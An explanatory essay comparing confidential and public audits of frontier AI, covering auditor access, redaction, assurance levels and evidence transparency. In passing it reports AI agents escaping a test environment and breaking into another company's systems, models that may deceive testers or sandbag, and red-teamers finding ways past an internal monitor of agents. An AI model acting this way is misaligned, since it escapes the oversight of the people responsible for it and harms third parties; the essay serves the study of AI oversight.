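# Confidential versus Public Auditing of Frontier AI Systems

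## What is audited, who looks, and who is told

An outside party audits a frontier AI system by checking the AI company's safety and security claims and practices against evidence and a standard. In a confidential audit, the auditor sees non-public material and keeps the evidence private, though it may publish its conclusions. In a public audit, the auditor publishes its methods and evidence so that others can judge or repeat the work. The reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026 fall between the two, and companies, auditors and researchers disagree about where such reviews should fall.

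Few laws specify what an auditor may see or publish, so both depend mostly on contracts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research on AI risk, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, observed that outsiders could rarely read the contracts. Some auditors have since published their terms.

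### The systems and the parties

A general-purpose AI model can carry out many tasks, such as writing text and programming. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable such models of its time, together with the software and hardware that run it. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best, so an unchanged system can lose that status as others improve.

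A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the company, and can try to train its safeguards away. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors ask for the raw chain of thought because it can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer does not show.

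An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model or a company, such as how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim that the model on sale is the one the company tested. An audit normally involves both, and it can cover the company as well as the model.

The company builds the system and holds nearly all the information about it. The auditor may be a nonprofit or a business. Anthropic works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Governments test models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have done before some releases, and also receive findings from others.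 The public includes users, business customers, insurers, independent researchers, and people who never use an AI system but still bear some of the risk.

### What an auditor can examine

Testing the model itself is the oldest practice. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Safeguards, the measures that stop a capable model from doing harm, need separate tests. Examples are training the model to refuse certain requests and adding a filter that blocks them. To learn what would happen if the safeguards failed, an auditor can ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has few or none of them.

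Companies also use their models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for auditing models during this period. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, when it is in its final version. The risk from internal use also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this wider kind of audit, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

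An auditor can also look beyond the model to the security of its weights, checking who can copy them and whether anyone would notice. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors can also examine data centres and computing records. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so an auditor who compares the computing power a company had with the uses it declared may find a training run that the company never mentioned. This check, called compute accounting, is technically hard, and at the less demanding of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

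Auditors can also use board minutes, approval emails, decision logs and staff interviews to establish whether a company followed its own rules when it released a model, or whether somebody waived them to meet a deadline.

### Access and disclosure

Debates about secrecy often confuse access with disclosure. Access is what the auditor is allowed to see and do, and disclosure is what people other than the auditor and the company later learn. The word "transparency" adds to the confusion because some writers use it for private reports to a regulator, while others, including Brundage and colleagues, use it only for full publication.

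Auditors' access to a model falls roughly into three grades. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access shows all the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), and lets the auditor retrain the model. These labels are not settled. Brundage and colleagues count a visible chain of thought as grey-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it under black-box access.

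Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from two other things an auditor needs, time and information about the model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a high level of access is less useful with so little time.

Employee-like access covers the model and much of what staff can see. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October 2026. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, may have much less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations, and warns that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

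Disclosure ranges from nothing, to conclusions alone, to a redacted report, to the full evidence. A company with a redaction right can remove non-public information from the auditor's report, and one with a veto right can stop its publication. When a company redacts a report, some auditors publish a redaction summary statement explaining whether the removed material mattered to their conclusions.

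The grid below combines the two scales, with a generic example in each cell.

| Access | Nothing published | Conclusions only | Redacted report | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | A bank tests a chatbot before buying it and keeps the results | A tester's verdict fills one paragraph of a company's release notes | A laboratory publishes its scores and leaves out the most dangerous questions | A university group tests a public product and posts every prompt and answer |
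| **Grey-box or white-box** | A government team studies a model's internals and briefs only ministers | A specialist confirms that a safeguard works as the company described | A specialist publishes methods and findings without the model's design | Researchers study a model with public weights and post their code and data |
| **Employee-like** | An auditor spends months inside and reports only to the board | An auditor reads internal records and publishes a one-page opinion | An auditor publishes a long report and marks the gaps | An accident inquiry publishes the logs, minutes and interviews behind its findings |

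Audits with deep access and little disclosure are at the bottom left, and those with shallow access and full disclosure are at the top right. Neither is obviously better, because the university group publishes everything it finds but may miss problems that can't be seen by using the product, and the auditor who reports only to the board may find those problems but be unable to tell anyone else.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose, show that how much a reviewer sees is only loosely linked to how much the public is told. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section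 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed about two weeks later, drew on extensive further non-public data from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on what was redacted. Readers therefore get the full text of the earlier, fairly light check, but must rely on METR to describe any important gaps in the published version of the later, deeper one.

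An audit can also limit both what auditors can examine and what they can publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. By contrast, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement", so no company could edit them.

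A single audit can have several levels of disclosure, with different versions for different readers. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, a lightly redacted version to other staff and relevant government bodies, and a summary to the public, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Transluce will deliver its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's six evaluators, who will work inside OpenAI for four months, have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Readers can then judge how far to trust a conclusion even when they cannot see the evidence.

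Giving an auditor access carries some risk even when the auditor publishes nothing, because its own files become a target. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and warns staff that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal something. In August METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. The consequences were limited, and METR treated both incidents as near-misses.

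### Five kinds of sensitive information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A finer division is more useful because the case for secrecy depends on the kind of information.

Dangerous know-how is information that would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. Developers withhold details of how they think a person might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and in biology even the test questions and answer keys may be unsafe to publish. Keeping this information secret protects third parties, and the secrecy has no natural end date.

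Security weaknesses include ways to bypass a filter and flaws in the defences around the model's weights. The reason to keep them confidential is just as serious but usually temporary, because the company can fix many of them and the auditor can then describe them. Some have no known fix, which makes it harder to decide when to disclose them.

Trade secrets cover a model's design, its training methods and the company's use of computing power. Even modest access can expose them. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the word probabilities the model returns. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. A leak mainly harms the company, which is free to waive secrecy.

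The interest in keeping personal data confidential, such as users' conversations or private material in a training set, belongs to the people concerned, and the company cannot simply waive it for them. Privacy law may restrict even what the auditor sees. In a public report, removing names or publishing only totals will often be enough to protect their privacy.

State secrets, such as classified intelligence about threats, belong to a government, so neither the company nor the auditor can decide to release them. A model's outputs on nuclear technology may come under similar legal controls, and export rules may bar foreign members of an audit team from seeing certain material.

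One record can belong to several kinds at once. A transcript in which a tester tricks a model into explaining how to make a pathogen contains both a recipe and a working method for defeating the safeguard. Contracts do not always make these distinctions. For example, OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase broad enough to cover embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model on them, and the score then means little.

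### Four tests

Any arrangement for access and disclosure can do well on one of the following tests and badly on another. For example, a government that keeps all the evidence secret limits the spread of dangerous knowledge but leaves outsiders nothing to check.

1. **Proliferation.** Does the arrangement spread dangerous capabilities, model weights or methods to people who lacked them? Leaks and thefts from the auditor count here as much as publication does.
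2. **Verifiability.** How much can someone outside the audit check for themselves? They may want to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and also whether the company showed the auditor everything that mattered.
3. **Capture.** Does the arrangement make it easier for the auditor to come to serve the company it audits? An auditor that relies on the company for access, money or future work has a reason to be gentle, and secrecy may hide the result.
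4. **Public trust.** Do people with no part in the audit have good reason to rely on it, and do they in fact rely on it? Most of them will never read the evidence, so publishing it may not win their trust, and they may also trust an audit that does not deserve it.

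## The case for confidential audits with published conclusions

Supporters of confidential audits want auditors to see a company's secrets, keep them confidential, and publish their conclusions. The fullest statement of this view is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work. Apart from the lead author, they do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

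Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, until October 2024. He then co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI but, apart from some pilots, does not conduct audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes him on what he learned at OpenAI about how companies treat outside testing: "They kind of write their own rules."

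### Why outside experts should see the secrets

Brundage and colleagues hold that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation." They think companies should publish more than they do, but expect unpublished information to matter more as AI improves. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where tests of public products won't find them. Because criminals and states already misuse AI, companies also have a reason to publish less about their safeguards. Systems built from several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output, and a more capable model may deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

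Publishing a technical record also does little for readers who can't interpret it. A company might report that its model refused nearly every dangerous request in a test. An expert would know to ask about the filters on the product being sold, the tools it can use and the instructions the company gives it, because these affect whether it would refuse the same requests, and any of them may have changed since the test.

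The company has plenty of experts, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on them alone. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The company also wants to release its product, so its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early. Outsiders at the UK and US government testing institutes have already found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them.

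Independent experts should examine AI companies' confidential information and publish their conclusions. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who are hired to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems. One good audit could also serve thousands of customers who could never do their own. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public oversight, both because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI oversight.

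These steps make a strong case for expert access but a weaker one for secrecy, because although some details must stay confidential, the company and the auditor may disagree about which ones. According to a person with knowledge of the AI companies' past dealings, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

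### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic made a similar case in October 2026, when it announced METR's employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not share everything relevant to safety. It wanted to protect information useful to malicious actors and commercially sensitive material, "like compute or training information." Evaluators would see this material instead and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

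The evidence behind an audit has been harder to publish than its conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might speed up its competitors' work.

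The reason for redacting methods that would speed up rivals is partly commercial, since faster rivals are stronger competitors. It may also be about safety, because anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI has grounds to keep the fastest methods from spreading. The same redaction serves both purposes, so a reader can't tell which one motivated it in a particular case.

### Candour

Another argument for confidentiality is that it leads companies to show auditors more and to search harder for their own problems. For example, an engineer may suspect that a safety filter fails in one language. If every finding goes straight to the public, testing the filter could lead to a bad headline or a lawsuit, so the easiest course is not to test it. If the finding goes first to an auditor and the board, the company can look for the fault and repair it.

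Penetration testing offers some support for confidential audits. Brundage and colleagues note that penetration testers think like attackers but work with the company to fix what they find, and they expect AI audits to allow time for repairs before publication too. They also conclude from aviation that safety reporting works only when the people who report are protected from retaliation.

But the candour argument rests on a prediction about incentives, and some incentives favour publication. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest that a company that expects an outside review may invest in better safeguards earlier. The prospect of a public report could strengthen that effect, since a company has less reason to hurry if it knows its faults will stay private. Allowing repairs before publication also changes what the public reads. Most of the sample findings in *Frontier AI Auditing* are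 favourable because the authors assume that the company will have had a chance to fix the problems. A reader of such a report would learn that a safety filter works but might never learn that it had failed for a year before it was fixed.

Keeping findings from the public doesn't remove companies' fear of leaks to rivals either. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff may well be less frank with an auditor while a colleague listens. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of auditing is that an auditor with several clients can compare them and spread good practice, which is harder if each evaluator can work at only one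 company at a time.

The candour argument justifies delaying publication at most. Once the engineers have repaired the filter, the fear of exposing the fault to attackers no longer justifies secrecy, though the company might still want it to avoid embarrassment.

### Two tiers of reporting

Brundage and colleagues propose the usual compromise, a full report for insiders and some regulators and a summary for the public. The full report covers the scope of the audit, the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations. It also lists what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused.

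The company can respond to a draft and correct factual errors in it. The company's objections stay in the audit record so that later readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Until a standard-setting body exists to settle disputes about redactions, an arbitrator does so. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

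A confidential audit can be repeated, but only by people the company has given access. The public summary has to state the scope, the level of confidence and the conclusions, but not the reasoning, and the company may write it itself. This arrangement protects secrets well and gives the board and regulators enough information to act on, but everyone else has to trust the auditor that the summary is fair.

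### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside reader needs a way to tell a quick check from a deep one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes but is likely to miss deliberate fraud. The two higher levels are meant to catch fraud as well.

**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers one AI system. The auditor questions several versions of the model, reads its chain of thought, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies a little internal information about the system. Otherwise, the auditor largely accepts the company's written statements without checking them. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. It will not reveal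 a secret training run or other intentional concealment.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor has grey-box access, interviews staff in several departments, and reads records of important decisions and of how the company used its computing power. The auditor also reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Company documents guide the work, but the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. For example, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one the company sells. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

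**AAL-3, high assurance**, covers the whole company for several years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, monitor the company continuously, and may examine any system or decision. They rely very little on the company's word, and someone other than the company must pay them. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but could miss a very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment. The paper acknowledges that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

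**AAL-4, very high assurance**, is for that sceptical party. Several independently chosen teams have full access to the organisation and make unannounced inspections. Computer logs show any tampering, specialists take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes, and employees can earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing power. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Evading detection should require an entirely new method or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

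The authors stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| **AAL-2** | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
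| **AAL-3** | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their target date for AAL-2 has passed, and METR's employee-like access at Anthropic provides much of what that level requires. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when they wrote. Until those levels are feasible, the conclusions of a confidential audit will depend on the assumption that the company did not set out to deceive the auditor, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't check that assumption.

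### What a reader can infer from a conclusion

The more likely an auditor is to find a serious problem, the more its statement that it found none should reassure readers. Suppose a reader puts the probability that a company has a serious hidden problem at *p*, and the auditor would catch a share *d* of such problems and never raise a false alarm. After the auditor reports no serious problem, the reader's estimate should fall to *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, the same published statement should lower the estimate to about 11% if the auditor would catch half of all serious problems, and to about 2% if it would catch nine in ten.

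A published conclusion is even less informative if the company can choose which report to publish. A company with a serious problem could hire three auditors who each independently catch half of such problems. There is a seven in eight chance that at least one of them would miss it and write a clean report. A reader who sees only that report, and knows how the company chose it, should lower their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 18%, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

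An assurance level and a list of what the auditor could not see both give the reader a rough idea of *d* without revealing any secrets. AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, covers disclosure of who the evaluator was, what it examined, and what limits it faced on access and publication. None of this information is dangerous, so there is little excuse for leaving it out of a public summary.

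An audit's published conclusion can be true of the product examined and still give a customer who reads only the headline the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error." For example, a company's best-known product may be safe while a riskier model runs internally, or its public service may be secure while its model weights are poorly protected.

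### Financial auditing without the accounting rules

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for this approach. Auditors read a company's private books and publish a short opinion, and investors rely on it without seeing the invoices. Brundage and colleagues take this as proof that outsiders can review highly sensitive information professionally. They also warn that auditors failed badly at Enron and Wirecard, and that much of the public still believes a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors do not promise.

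Even a sound financial audit relies on two things that AI audits lack. The auditor's short opinion accompanies the company's much longer public accounts, and in it the auditor states that those accounts follow a published set of rules. A reader who knows the rules knows roughly what the opinion means. AI companies publish risk reports and test results, but not in an agreed form, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Experts also don't agree on how large a change to a model should trigger a new audit.

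Existing regulation generally requires AI companies to have some kind of safety policy, but in some places the policy need not be detailed. An auditor may therefore correctly confirm that a company followed a weak policy. The measurements are also unsettled. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes many open questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

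Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the paper offers only a vision and that real auditing standards need much more detail. He calls AEF-1, which some of AVERI's staff helped write, an early "bronze standard", and wants a more ambitious "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when a company must show an auditor how it trained a model.

Confidential audits can be useful even without a standard. An auditor can still verify a narrow factual claim, such as whether the company ran a test as it described, and a one-line conclusion about that is easy to understand. A broad conclusion, such as "the risk is low", depends on the auditor's own judgement of how much risk is acceptable and which evidence counts, so this is where readers most need to see the reasoning.

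### Overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues' main reply is that the public would not have to trust unsupervised auditors. They propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification for everyone and further certificates in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still help with limited tasks. Qualified people are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than auditors can. Kahn reported that Brundage's answer is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities.

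Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but not that each audit is done well. The proposal therefore also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To limit political and industry influence, several governments could appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

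This is the most convincing of the replies, especially the suggestion that a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The secrets would stay inside a small group, but another auditor could check the first one's conclusions. The public would still have to trust the overseer, though, and a body with the power to punish auditors would probably need new laws. In the meantime, the paper recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

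Published conclusions can go out of date, so each one would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed significantly. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as company governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or incident, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst and report accordingly, as financial auditors can.

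Expiry dates are inexpensive and reveal no secrets, so companies and auditors could adopt them now. They work best at the higher assurance levels, where monitoring is continuous. After an AAL-1 audit ends, the auditor may learn of a change to the model only if the company discloses it.

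## The case for publishing the evidence

Readers of a confidential audit have to accept the auditor's judgement because they can't see the evidence behind it. This matters less when experts agree on how to weigh such evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that they have no such agreement about the risk of people losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, an aim she calls evidence transparency. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives her personal views.

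### Why verification may be premature

By September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted against human intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Some researchers and executives wanted the whole industry to slow down, and people began discussing how outside evaluators might verify that companies kept to an agreed pace. Cotra thinks this work is valuable but worries that it comes too early.

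An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong and there is an accepted way to test it. According to Cotra, claims about loss of control usually meet neither condition. Companies' statements are too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the benchmark. In her view, no one can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

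Suppose a company says its monitoring system catches 95% of attempts by AI agents to evade it. An auditor could verify that figure by repeating the company's test, but would not learn whether the staged attempts resemble what a more capable agent would try. To find that out, someone has to invent new attempts and see which get through. METR's *Updates* reports that an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

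Cotra wants more investigations that work like science, in which outsiders form hypotheses about risk and look for creative ways to test them. The results could help companies, governments and scientists agree on how large the risks are and which precautions work. Once they turned that agreement into technical standards, auditors would have something definite to verify.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes a related proposal for companies' own publications. The risk reports it describes compile the evidence on current and near-future dangers and discuss the biggest problems with the company's precautions. A company writing a safety case has less reason to dwell on evidence of danger.

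Cotra's argument is weaker for the narrow factual claims that an auditor can already verify. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, which draws on discussions with Cotra, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and suggests that the two may require different skills, and perhaps different organisations. If auditors published the facts, anyone could attempt the analysis.

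### Three benefits of publication

The first benefit Cotra describes is that companies can learn from each other. If one company finds a good way to monitor its agents, the others need enough detail to build it into their own systems and learn whether it works there. Competitors face social and legal obstacles to exchanging such detail privately, and Cotra says attempts at a private programme have proved very difficult. Company researchers therefore learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which seldom include enough practical detail.

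This benefit conflicts with one of the companies' main reasons for secrecy. Details that let a rival copy a safety method may also reveal how to train a more capable model. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. The conflict should be milder for a technique like monitoring than for changes to training, because monitoring does little to make a model more capable.

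Publication would also let outside scientists contribute more to discussions of standards, since they currently know too little about what happens inside the companies to add much. Cotra expects them to bring new ideas and different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from faster progress than company employees do. She thinks their involvement would probably lead the industry to a different balance between safety and speed.

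Outsiders who have the figures can also question a company's choice of words. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, although the private version of its report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* makes a similar case for more detailed safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. Outsiders could then judge whether a company was preparing adequately and raise the alarm if it wasn't.

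Finally, publishing the evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a careful investigation and a careless one look the same. Suppose an evaluator reports no sign of sabotage in a company's records. A reader who learns that the evaluator read 200 transcripts, all chosen by the company, will see that it could easily have missed a rare problem. The evidence helps the reader estimate the share of serious problems that the auditor would catch (*d* in the earlier calculation). Cotra adds that companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

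This is the most important of the three benefits, because an evaluator that expects criticism has a reason to be careful even if nobody repeats its work. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do some of the same checking, but only in private.

### How far publication can go

Cotra concedes that perfect evidence transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies redact their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, had an appendix on its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. She still thinks someone who reads the report carefully can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers also have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying. And since an evaluator can publish only what it saw, they have to trust that the company gave it a fair selection of records.

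Redaction can weaken the investigation as well as the report. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra describes how METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each question to the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR could ask whether a model "thought" in a form other than English, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had foreseen. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the answers. Once the companies had finished their redactions, METR could consult more widely, and other experts raised many new considerations.

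Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies evidently worried about what readers would make of their answers, which gives some support to the argument that companies are more candid in private. However, they vetted their answers carefully even though they were free to redact what they had shared, so a promise of confidentiality may not produce much candour either.

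The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, makes a far more radical proposal. Its *ai 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately, as part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. The transparency is mainly meant to help governments and companies make better decisions, but it would also make it harder for them to abuse their power.

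Cotra thinks publishing the evidence would make it almost trivial to check whether a company was following a rule, because outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could examine it themselves. But companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system built on outside auditing is much more likely.

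### METR's redaction summary statements

METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and its agreements with companies determine how much of that evidence it can publish. In October 2026, METR set out its approach to assessments, under which it keeps the right to tell readers about redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

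METR begins each report with a redaction summary statement, which covers what the company was entitled to remove and whether it did so. If the removed material mattered to a conclusion, METR describes the gap as well as it can. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

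A good statement also tells readers about edits that leave no visible gap. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the reviewers still disclosed in their statement that they had made minor changes in response to the company's feedback, and that their conclusions hadn't changed while the company checked the text.

These statements take little effort to write and show readers how much they are taking on trust. When METR reports no important redactions, readers can assume that they have most of the evidence that mattered to it. But they have to trust METR's view of what is important. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that this judgement was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without METR qualifying its statement or noting the removals in the text. A scientist with a different hypothesis might have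 wanted those details.

A statement is also a poor substitute for the evidence when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Much of what Anthropic redacted in November could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Other scientists could have helped most with this material, but they couldn't see it.

### Legal protection for independent testers

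An older campaign for public auditing began with people who tested AI systems without an invitation from the companies. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but a serious test may involve tricking it into producing harmful material. The terms of use often forbid this, and the company could close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. To stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

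Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of reports, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. They followed the example of software security, where researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw first and publish after the company has had time to fix it.

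Safe harbours suit public auditing because no contract gives the company control over the tester's report. Many independent testers can also try languages and uses that a small audit team would not think of. However, safe harbours don't give researchers access to a company's internal systems, and much of the concern in 2026 is about what happens there. Investigating it requires the company's records as well as legal protection. In July, after incidents involving AI agents, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, including what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

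### Models that anyone can inspect

Advocates of companies publishing their model weights for anyone to download ("open weights") make an even stronger claim for public auditing. In 2023, Mozilla organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists transparency and scientific research among the benefits of open models.

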